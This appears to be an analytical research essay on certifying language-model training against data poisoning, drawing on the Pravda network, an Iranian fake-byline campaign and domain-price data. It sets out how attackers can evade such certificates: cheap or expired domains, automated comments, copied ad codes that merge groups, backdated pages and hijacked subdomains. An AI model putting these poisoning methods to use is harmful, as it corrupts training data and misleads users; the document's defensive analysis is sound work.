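In October 2026, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts behind an Iranian campaign that placed articles in online publications under the names of seven fake journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names across roughly a dozen outlets, published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026 (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

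The table shows what a certificate would have to cover if every article had become one training point.

| Unit | Count | Certificate needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points | nearly 100 articles | about 100 |
| Domains | about a dozen outlets | about 12 |
| Contributors | seven bylines | 7 |
| Actors | one operation | 1 |

According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles under four of the false names, so grouping the articles by byline would split up that outlet's articles. An article by "Sofia Gonzalez" appeared in both LA Progressive and CounterPunch, so grouping by outlet would split up the work under that byline.

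The count of seven is also available only in hindsight. OpenAI could connect the bylines because the operators used its software to prepare their articles. A developer who crawled the outlets would have seen what looked like seven unrelated freelance writers. The operators could also have invented 70 names almost as easily.

This was an influence campaign aimed at readers, and nobody has shown that the articles reached a training set or changed a model. The campaign shows that a small operation can get past human editors at about a dozen publications, although some of the articles appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, where editors don't review posts.

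An attacker can use automated comments to spread text over hundreds of domains, so splitting the data by domain name does little to contain it. Graf and colleagues model their attacker on the operator of a social botnet, who uses browser-automation software to control many accounts through ordinary web pages. Such an operator can open a new account on every site, so grouping the comments by account doesn't help much either.

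### The Pravda network

The largest known case of one operation with many websites is the Pravda network, which republishes posts from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks it, notes that the network produces no original content. The company's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) gives the network's size as more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages, an average of about 170,000 per website.

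The number of websites in the Pravda network depends on who counts them and how. The American Sunlight Project (2025) counted 182 domains and subdomains. *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and CheckFirst, reports that the operators had registered separate domains for different countries. In autumn 2024 they redirected many of these to subdomains of one domain, news-pravda.com, which had 140 subdomains by early 2025.

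This move made the network much easier to cover with a certificate that counts poisoned data by domain. If the developer hashes domain names into 500 parts, 88 websites with separate domains reach about 81 parts on average. The same websites all go into a single part if they are subdomains of one name. The operators presumably had other reasons for the move, and they could undo it by registering new names.

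The network's pages reach Common Crawl, a source of raw material for training sets. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 archived articles from the English-language site there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if only 3% of the 40,000 passed a developer's filters, the rate for pages from the Nepenthes tarpit, one domain would supply about 1,200 training points.

Evidence of an effect on models is much weaker. DFRLab tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would reproduce an article when given its first sentence. The model's training data end in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the researchers used older Russian material. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times, but nothing from Reliable Russian News, a propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

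DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data and will almost certainly skew future models. The tests support the first claim for a few texts, but they don't measure the effect on future models. If a model recites an article, that shows the article was in its training data, but not that the model treats the article's claims as true or repeats them when asked a normal question. A model can also learn a claim without memorising the wording, so failure to recite an article doesn't rule out that the model learned its claims.

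An attacker may also hold many domains that supply no points. DFRLab checked pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media through many websites. The article text loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do, so the archived pages DFRLab checked contained no article text.

Studies differ widely on how often chatbots repeat the network's false claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in 2025 that they did so in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and found that 5% of the 416 answers supported the disinformation. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, nearly all of them to narrow questions about details that mainstream media hadn't covered. Alyukov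 and colleagues therefore blame *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources are scarce, rather than successful manipulation of the models.

The Global Disinformation Index, a research organisation, deliberately chose topics with such gaps. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The difference between 5% and 70% therefore reflects the choice of questions at least as much as the models. In both studies the chatbots could search the web, so neither result shows what the models had learned in training. A training certificate does not protect against false pages that a chatbot finds while answering.

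### Platforms with many contributors

Wikipedia isn't the only domain that is too large to count as one unit. Suppose 60% of the code used to train a coding assistant comes from one platform, such as GitHub, and the developer splits the data by domain into 500 parts, training one model on each. One model then trains on at least 60% of the code, nearly 750 times the average for the other 499, and the platform's millions of programmers share that model's single vote.

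Some platforms, such as blogspot.com, give every user a subdomain, so a developer could treat each subdomain as a separate source. But the same rule would count news-pravda.com as 140 sources. The names have the same form in both cases, so a developer needs outside knowledge to tell whether the subdomains belong to many independent writers or to one operation.

If the training data is split by account, an attacker with 250 free accounts can put poisoned data in up to 250 parts, and someone who takes over the platform can put it in all of them.

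A compromise is to reserve a fixed block of parts for the platform. Suppose its accounts hash into 50 of the 500 parts, and all other domains hash into the remaining 450. One malicious account can then change only one part, while any number of fake accounts, or a takeover of the whole platform, can change at most 50. By the same voting proof as before, a certificate of 60 parts would cover the entire platform plus ten other domains.

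The block also spreads the platform's code over 50 models instead of one. Each of these models still trains on more than 13 times as much code as a model outside the block, and all the platform's contributors together have only a tenth of the votes. A bigger block would give the contributors more votes but make a takeover harder to cover. The developer has to choose the block's size before seeing which accounts are malicious, and the platform has to provide reliable account records.

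### Mirrors and syndication

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone republish its articles, and some websites copy them in bulk. If 12 of these sites copy a malicious edit, the edit changes the content of 13 domains, including Wikipedia's own. The attacker controls none of the 12 sites, but the proof counts every domain whose content changes, whoever changed it. A certificate for nine domains would therefore not cover this one edit.

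Further edits don't add to the count under a split by domain as long as the copies stay on the same 13 domains, so a certificate of 13 would cover a thousand edits that these sites all copy. Splitting by content is worse here because each mirror may add its own menus or headings. The 13 versions of one article can then go into 13 different parts, and each further edited article can reach 13 more.

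News agencies and press-release services cause a similar problem, except that the set of sites can differ for each text. Press releases appeal to attackers because the sender pays for wide distribution. DFRLab found that Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce one from China's state television almost word for word. The Iranian articles also spread partly through republication, so the operators may not have had to persuade an editor at every outlet.

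The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024) and its partners used a tool called the Information Laundromat to trace how RT's articles reappear on other websites, including mirrors. But overall duplication rates for training sets, such as the 45% of RefinedWeb's documents that another MinHash pass would have removed, don't separate mirrors from other repeats. A developer therefore can't use them to work out how many domains one Wikipedia edit typically reaches.

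Copying can also bring material into Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles, most of them to crimea-news.com, one of the network's oldest sites. If an editor repeats a false claim along with the link, every Wikipedia mirror may copy the claim.

Copying by other websites is harder to handle than the effects of a duplicate filter. A developer can read the filter's code and work out the largest number of changes that one insertion can cause, but no such code limits how many websites will later repeat a claim.

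### Grouping by several keys

Since each unit misses something, a developer might combine them and treat two websites as one source if they share an owner, an account, an advertising code or near-duplicate text. DFRLab used similar clues to connect early websites of the Pravda network to the company TigerWeb. It found the same Google advertising code on fourteen news sites and on TigerWeb's own site. It also found that the sites shared analytics accounts and internet addresses and ran identical software.

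An automatic rule can go badly wrong because links form chains. Take six invented websites, A to F:

| Shared key | Sites it links |
| --- | --- |
| Advertising code | A and B |
| Near-duplicate agency report | B and C |
| Freelance writer's account | C and D |
| Internet address | D and E |
| Registered owner | E and F |

Grouping the six sites by any one of these keys would leave five groups, but using all five keys together puts them into one group, even though A and F have nothing in common.

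The same thing happens at scale. Suppose there are very many websites, and each has on average c links to other sites chosen at random. The share S of all sites that end up in the largest group then satisfies a standard equation from the theory of random graphs:

S = 1 − e^(−cS).

| Average links per site (c) | Share of sites in the largest group |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | close to 0% |
| 1.2 | 31% |
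| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

The largest group of linked sites contains a negligible share of the web when sites average less than one link each, but 80% of it when they average two. If the developer puts each group into one part, most of the data then goes to a single model. Every extra key adds links, so a rule that seems slightly stricter can push the average above one link per site.

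Links between real websites aren't random, and one popular service can falsely link thousands of sites. Several internet addresses that DFRLab lists for newer Pravda sites belong to Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for millions of unrelated websites. Human investigators can discount such a match, but a rule that links all sites with the same address would group the unrelated ones too. Requiring two shared keys would remove many false links, but it would also let an attacker avoid detection by varying one more detail.

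Attackers can also create links on purpose, which breaks the certificate. Levine and Feizi's proof requires that a point's part depend only on the point itself. Suppose instead that the hash of the alphabetically first domain name in each group determines the group's part. An attacker copies the advertising codes of ten publishers, which are visible in their pages' source, into one new page. If the publishers were in ten groups in ten different parts, those groups merge into one. Nine groups move to the tenth group's part, so all ten parts change. A certificate of nine doesn't cover this single insertion, and a page with more codes could change more parts.

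Near-duplicate clusters have the same defect. Whether two texts belong to one cluster can depend on a third text that resembles both, so adding or deleting the third text can move other people's documents to different parts.

A developer can avoid this by calculating each text's label from that text alone, for example from a single number in its MinHash signature. Two texts with a similarity of 0.9 then have a 90% chance of getting the same label, so on average about 11 of 12 such mirrors would go to the same part as the original. The vote's proof still holds because no other text affects the label. This would work well for mirrors whose owners aren't trying to evade it, but an attacker who writes 250 versions of a text can still choose ones with different labels.

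To group websites by owner, the developer can use a list of sites known to belong together, such as those CheckFirst tracks. The list satisfies the hash condition if the developer freezes it before assigning the data and doesn't derive it from the data. All the listed sites then count as one source, but the list misses networks that nobody has discovered yet.

Another option is to keep the keys separate and hold two votes. One set of models trains on data split by domain, another on data split by contributor, and the system answers only if both votes agree. An attack must then exceed both certificates to make the system give a different answer. Suppose each vote had a certificate of nine in the Iranian case. A dozen outlets could change the first vote, but seven contributors couldn't change the second, so the worst outcome would be no answer.

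This follows from applying the voting proof twice. It avoids merging groups, but it doubles the number of models, and an attacker who defeats either vote can make the system refuse to answer. It also needs better records of contributors than printed bylines. It fails against an attacker who has both many domains and many accounts.

### Agreement across sites

For general web data, Carlini and colleagues instead suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then need to get the item onto enough sites to meet the threshold, either by controlling them or by persuading their owners.

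The rule works if the sites are independent. Suppose each of five sites has a 5% chance of publishing a certain false claim. If they decide independently, the chance that all five publish it is about one in three million. If four of them copy the fifth, that chance is 5%.

One attacker can easily make many websites appear to agree. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how more than twenty websites linked to the network reported a phone call between Ukraine's president and Belgium's prime minister. There was no evidence that the two leaders had discussed what the articles alleged. A rule that requires a story to appear on ten websites would accept this one. Counting registered domains instead would reduce the total to one if all the sites were subdomains of news-pravda.com, but not if the operators used separate domain names.

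Outside websites may not be independent either. *Link by link* (2025), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, found links to Pravda articles from 919 sites outside the network between July 2024 and July 2025. Analysts read one page from each of the 303 sites in English. Of those pages, 81% treated the Pravda article as credible, and only 3% explained that it came from a Russia-aligned operation.

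A page that links to a Pravda article isn't necessarily repeating a false claim, because many Pravda articles are copies of ordinary news. But when several reputable sites repeat a false claim, a count of domains doesn't show that they got it from the same source. Links from other sites may also help the network's own pages get into training data, since Common Crawl takes more pages from sites that many others link to.

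Requiring agreement between sites offers the least protection in data voids, which are topics that no reliable site covers, because an attacker can supply every page about them. Raising the number of sites that must agree makes this harder, but it also removes true information that only a few sites publish. A higher threshold still doesn't stop an attacker who posts the same comment on hundreds of sites, because the comment then meets it.

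The rule also conflicts with deduplication, which deletes the repeats that the rule counts, so a developer would have to count sites before removing duplicates. Like a duplicate filter, the rule also weakens a certificate measured in points. Suppose the threshold is five sites and four already carry an item, with one page each. If an attacker publishes it on a fifth, all five pages enter the training data, so one insertion causes five changes. A certificate that covers nine changes after filtering therefore covers only one before it.

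A vote among models trained on different domains uses agreement without deleting anything, and it keeps its full certificate. The result still depends on what the sites copied from one another. If 400 of 500 models were trained on sites that repeated the same false report, and the other 100 give the correct answer, the false answer wins with a certificate of about 150 domains.

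## Can the budget be stated in time or money?

An attacker can usually get more points, accounts or domains, but can't publish anything in the past and has to pay for each domain. A certificate could therefore state its budget in months of attack, and any certificate's budget can be converted into the amount of money it would cost to exceed it.

### Earliness and duration

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, give every training point a *birth date*, the time when it became available for collection. They then measure an attack in two ways, with no limit on the number of poisoned points:

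- **Earliness** is how long before the end of data collection the attack began. It runs from the earliest birth date of any point that the attacker inserted or removed.
- **Duration** is how long the attack lasted, from the earliest of those dates to the latest.

If collection ends in December and the attacker posts from March to May, the earliness is ten months and the duration is three, counting the first and last month. Neither figure depends on how many documents the attacker posts.

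### One model per month

Their defence, *temporal aggregation*, resembles partition aggregation with calendar periods as the parts. Each month, the developer trains one new model on the latest data and leaves the older models unchanged. The newest models, say 24 of them, then vote.

An attack that began τ months ago can have changed only the newest τ models, because the older ones finished training before it started. In the worst case, all τ of them now vote for the same rival. Among the older models, let w be the winner's votes and r the rival's. As before, t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The prediction is safe from every attack with an earliness of up to τ months if, for every rival,

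w − r ≥ τ + t.

In an invented example, 24 monthly models classify a headline by vote. Twenty vote "politics", four vote "world news", and "politics" wins ties. Suppose the four "world news" votes come from the oldest models. If an attack began eight months ago, the 16 older models vote 12 to 4 for "politics", and that lead of eight is just enough to force a tie if all eight newer models vote "world news". If it began nine months ago, the lead among the 15 older models is only seven, which the nine newer models could overturn, so the certificate is eight months. If the four "world news" votes come from the newest models instead, the certificate rises to 12 months, because a recent attacker gains nothing from models that already vote "world news". Twelve months is also the most that 24 monthly models can certify, even when the vote is unanimous.

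An attack of limited duration could have happened at any time, so the duration proof checks every run of consecutive models. In both versions of the example, the prediction is safe from attacks lasting up to eight months. Each model can also learn from several months of data, but then a short attack can affect more models. With n months per model, an attack lasting τ months can change τ + n − 1 models. With three months per model, the same votes would certify a duration of only six months.

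Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published in 41 categories between February 2012 and December 2017. For each of the last 35 months, the models categorised that month's headlines using only data from earlier months. A pretrained language model turned each headline into a list of numbers, and each monthly model was a small classifier that took those numbers as input.

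A single classifier trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time. Training on the latest 12 months lowered this to 53.15%, because the news changes. Accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%, but accuracy on travel rose from 52% to 62%.

Accuracy dropped very little with 24 monthly models voting. For a share of the headlines that was sizeable relative to the 54.09% baseline, the prediction was correct and safe from attacks that began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier. The duration certificates covered attacks lasting up to 6 to 9 months. They are shorter because they also have to cover attacks that ended long ago.

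Much longer certificates would be difficult because covering two years takes at least 48 monthly models, and the oldest would classify today's news using training data from four years ago. The certificate also does not cover the pretrained language model, which all the classifiers share.

A patient attacker can exceed a budget stated in months with very few points. Wang and Feizi note that when each model learns from a single month, the usual certificate in points also holds. In the first version of the example, that certificate is eight points. The proof covers a million documents posted within eight months, but it doesn't cover one document a month for nine months. The Iranian campaign with seven false bylines produced only about 100 articles over 16 months. Covering that duration would take at least 32 monthly models that all agree.

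### Who controls the dates

The proofs assume that every poisoned point has a birth date from the time when the attacker was active. Whether this holds depends on who sets the date. A HuffPost contributor can submit a misleading headline but can't choose its publication date, whereas people who run their own websites can print any date.

An author's dates can be very unreliable. Windows programs, for example, record when they were compiled, but nothing forces that record to be accurate. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) compared these records with the dates on which a malware-scanning service first received each file. In a test set of about 540,000 programs, the two dates were within 30 days of each other for only 22%.

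Many of these gaps have innocent causes. A program may exist for years before anyone submits it, and some build tools replace the time with a fixed marker. But attackers also backdate files. Raff and Kapoor cite POSHSPY, malware that gave files dates before 2013 to exploit detectors that were less likely to flag old files. They also trained models to estimate when each file first appeared, but none of the models produced a useful chronological order.

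Web pages often have publication dates, but the dates need checking. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) reports that 87.2% of 7,553 web addresses had some publication time. Many gave only the day, which is precise enough for monthly models. In *ReGKG-2025* (2026), a reconstructed database of news coverage, 2.9% of the records had a publication time later than a web archive's capture of the page. A developer can discard such impossible dates. A backdated page is harder to detect because it looks like an old page that the crawler missed.

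The date the collector first saw the content is safer. Web crawls already record when they capture a page, and Zhang and colleagues found that the tarpit page's timestamp in FineWeb matched Common Crawl's capture time to the second. A crawler can't capture a page before the attacker publishes it, so earliness certificates work with these dates.

Duration certificates can still fail. If an attacker publishes 1,000 pages in one afternoon and the crawler takes nine months to find them all, the poisoned points have dates spread over nine months. The attack's duration therefore has to include the time the pages stay online, which the attacker can extend without effort.

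A malicious edit made just before a Wikipedia snapshot fits the assumption well. Wikipedia logs the exact time of every edit, and the attacker may be active for less than an hour. The edit affects only one month's data if the developer keeps each month's snapshot as collected and editors undo the edit before the next snapshot.

The developer must not keep only the current version of each article, dated by its last edit, because a malicious edit to an article last changed in 2021 would remove a point dated 2021 and insert one dated today. The attack would then count as having begun in 2021, even if it took only an hour.

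Expired domains in a fixed list of images break the assumption. If the developer goes by the dates in the list, somebody who bought a domain last week can poison data dated 2021. If the developer goes by the download date, nearly all the images have the same date, so they can't be divided into separate periods for voting.

The cryptographic hashes that Carlini and colleagues recommended partly solve this problem, because they tie each image to the date when the maintainer first saw it. But someone who takes over a working domain can still withdraw old images, and removing points also counts as poisoning. A dated archive of the content itself avoids both problems, as long as nobody can alter it.

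Later research has mostly used other budgets. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), Bose, Lessard and colleagues describe Wang and Feizi's setting as the closest to their own, but they study attackers who watch a model as it updates and adapt their poison to it. Their budget is the probability that each arriving point is poisoned. Their certificate gives an upper limit on the long-run average damage, and so far they can calculate it only for estimating averages and simple linear classifiers. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) sets its budget as the number of changed points or the size of the changes.

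Adapting doesn't help an attacker against temporal aggregation, because the proof covers every possible choice of poison within the permitted months. A system that learns from its own users is an exception. If poisoned answers influence what honest users write the following month, the attack keeps affecting the data after the attacker stops.

### The price of exceeding a certificate

Stating a budget in money requires knowing the price of controlling each unit, but it doesn't require a new proof. The value of a certificate that holds for up to k poisoned units is the lowest cost of controlling k + 1 units. A successful attack must cost at least this much, though an attack that exceeds the certificate may still fail.

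Carlini and colleagues priced about 41,000 LAION-400M images at no more than $60 a year, or about 0.15 cents each. At this rate, the ten images needed to exceed a certificate of nine points cost 1.5 cents. But the attacker has to buy at least one whole domain, assumed here to cost $10 a year. The ten domains needed to exceed a certificate of nine domains cost $100 a year.

| Certificate | Needed to exceed it | Cost at the average rate | Smallest real purchase |
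| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 points | 10 images | 1.5 cents | $10 |
| 249 points | 250 images | 37 cents | $10 |
| 9 domains | 10 domains | $100 | $100 |
| 250 domains | 251 domains | $2,510 | $2,510 |

Counting domains instead of points raises the price per unit nearly 7,000 times, from 0.15 cents to $10. But the attacker's total cost of exceeding a certificate of nine rises only from $10 to $100, which almost anyone can afford. A certificate would have to cover 999 domains to raise that cost to $10,000, and that would require about 2,000 models in complete agreement.

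Adding a time limit doesn't raise the attacker's cost much either. Suppose the developer holds one vote by domain and another by month, and the system answers only if the two votes agree. An attacker might need ten domains and nine months of activity to force a wrong answer. Registration fees cover a full year, so the cost would still be $100, although the attacker would have to start much earlier.

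The $10 price is a rough figure. The wholesale price of a .com name was due to rise from $10.26 to $10.97 in November 2026, according to Domain Name Wire's *Breaking: Verisign raising wholesale .com prices* (2026). Other names can be much cheaper. In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) looked up prices for 14,474 domains that criminals had registered for phishing. The prices ranged from $0.78 to $69, and nearly half were $2 or less.

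Ten domains at $2 each cost $20, but they may not supply any training points. A newly invented domain won't appear in a fixed list of URLs like LAION-400M, and Common Crawl collects few pages from obscure domains.

Small price differences seem to influence criminals who buy many domains. Nosyk and colleagues found that each dollar off the registration fee was associated with 49% more malicious domains. They also report that spammers moved to other domain endings after the Chinese registry raised its minimum price from 12–15 cents to $10 and tightened its requirements. A poisoner who needs only ten names has less reason to care about the fee, and one who pays with stolen credit cards has even less.

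Filtering the data raises the price per poisoned point, but not by enough to keep the number of points small. *TARE* (2026) notes that an extra document costs an attacker almost nothing, so one who wants 250 documents in the training set can submit 25,000 if a filter removes 99% of them. An expired domain with 7,000 images would still supply about 70 after such a filter, which is more than a certificate for nine points covers.

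An attacker may not have to buy any domains. By the earlier estimate, about 4% of comments posted on other people's pages would reach a training set, so an attacker would need about 250 attempts to get comments from ten different sites into the data. Graf and colleagues consider even 100,000 to a million attempts feasible with automated commenting. Where moderators don't remove the comments, exceeding a certificate of nine domains this way costs no more than exceeding one of nine points, and both cost far less than $100.

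The same problem arises in phishing detection, where attackers disguise websites rather than poison training data. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) counts website changes that take a day or less as one unit per step, and those that take weeks, such as building up a domain's age or traffic, as four. For all four types of classifier tested, the smallest total needed for a successful disguise had a median of two units.

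They also proved that if at least half of the detected phishing sites can escape by making a single change at the lowest cost, the median cost of escaping can't be higher than that. A better classifier helps only if it stops the cheap changes from working. A poisoning certificate has the same limitation, because making some sources expensive doesn't raise its value while enough cheap ones remain.

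### Weighting sources by age or reputation

A developer can make an attack more expensive by giving less influence to sources that are cheap to poison. Suppose 50 models, each trained on a different group of domains, vote on an answer and all agree. If a tie would go to the rival answer, an attacker has to switch 25 votes. The table compares three ways of organising the vote, using invented prices.

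| Organisation of the vote | Cheapest way to change the result |
| --- | --- |
| Any domain can join any part | $250: 25 parts at $10 each |
| 20 parts for cheap domains at $10, 30 parts for domains that cost at least $500, equal votes | $2,700: all 20 cheap parts and five expensive ones |
| The same parts, with votes in proportion to the price | $7,600: half of all the votes |

In the third row, each model gets one vote per dollar of the price of the cheapest source in its part. An attacker with B dollars can switch at most B votes, which narrows the winner's lead by at most 2B. The usual voting proof therefore certifies the prediction against any budget, in dollars, below half the lead. However, the 20 models trained on cheap domains together have only 1.3% of the votes, so honest new websites have almost no influence.

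The developer also needs to estimate each domain's price, and the available signals are incomplete. *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset for warning readers about misinformation, gives several signals for 2,672 domains. It has registration dates for 87% of them, with a median age of 14 years, but only 26% appeared on a list of the million most popular websites. Popularity can also depend on links from other sites, so if the developer calculates it from the training data, one inserted page can move other domains to different parts and break the proof.

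An old domain is expensive only if an attacker has to age it, and attackers can often buy or steal one instead. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) describes how spammers buy expired domains because other websites still link to them and some search engines rank older domains higher. Miramirkhani and colleagues argue in *Domains Do Change Their Spots* that some domains that people and software still trust attract little interest from professional buyers. An attacker may therefore get one without outbidding anybody.

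Whether the buyer inherits the weight depends on how the developer measures the domain's age. *Prediction of Domain Values* (2017) notes that a new registration date replaces the old one after a domain expires, while the oldest copy in the Internet Archive still shows how long the site has been public. The buyer of an expired domain would therefore inherit a weight based on the archive but not one based on the registration date. If the owner sells the domain before it expires, the registration date stays the same, so the buyer would inherit the weight under either measure.

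A developer could reset the weight whenever a domain seems to change hands. *Domain-Z* presents an algorithm that uses records of how domain names resolve to internet addresses to flag possible changes of ownership. Over six years, the study identified 27,758 domains from public blacklists, and another 238,279 that malware had contacted, that expired before somebody re-registered them for malicious purposes. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes a similar rule that website administrators can use to block files from recently registered domains.

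If a domain got no votes until three years after its last change of owner, an attacker paying $10 a year per domain would spend about $300 on ten domains instead of $100. The extra $200 would deter few attackers, but the three-year wait might deter many more.

The wait doesn't help if the attacker takes over only part of a domain. Companies sometimes leave a subdomain pointing to a cloud service they no longer use, and an attacker can claim the abandoned address. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) found that 98.51% of the domains with hijacked subdomains were more than a year old, and most were more than ten. The main domain keeps its owner and registration date, so the attacker gets the domain's full weight without paying for it or waiting.
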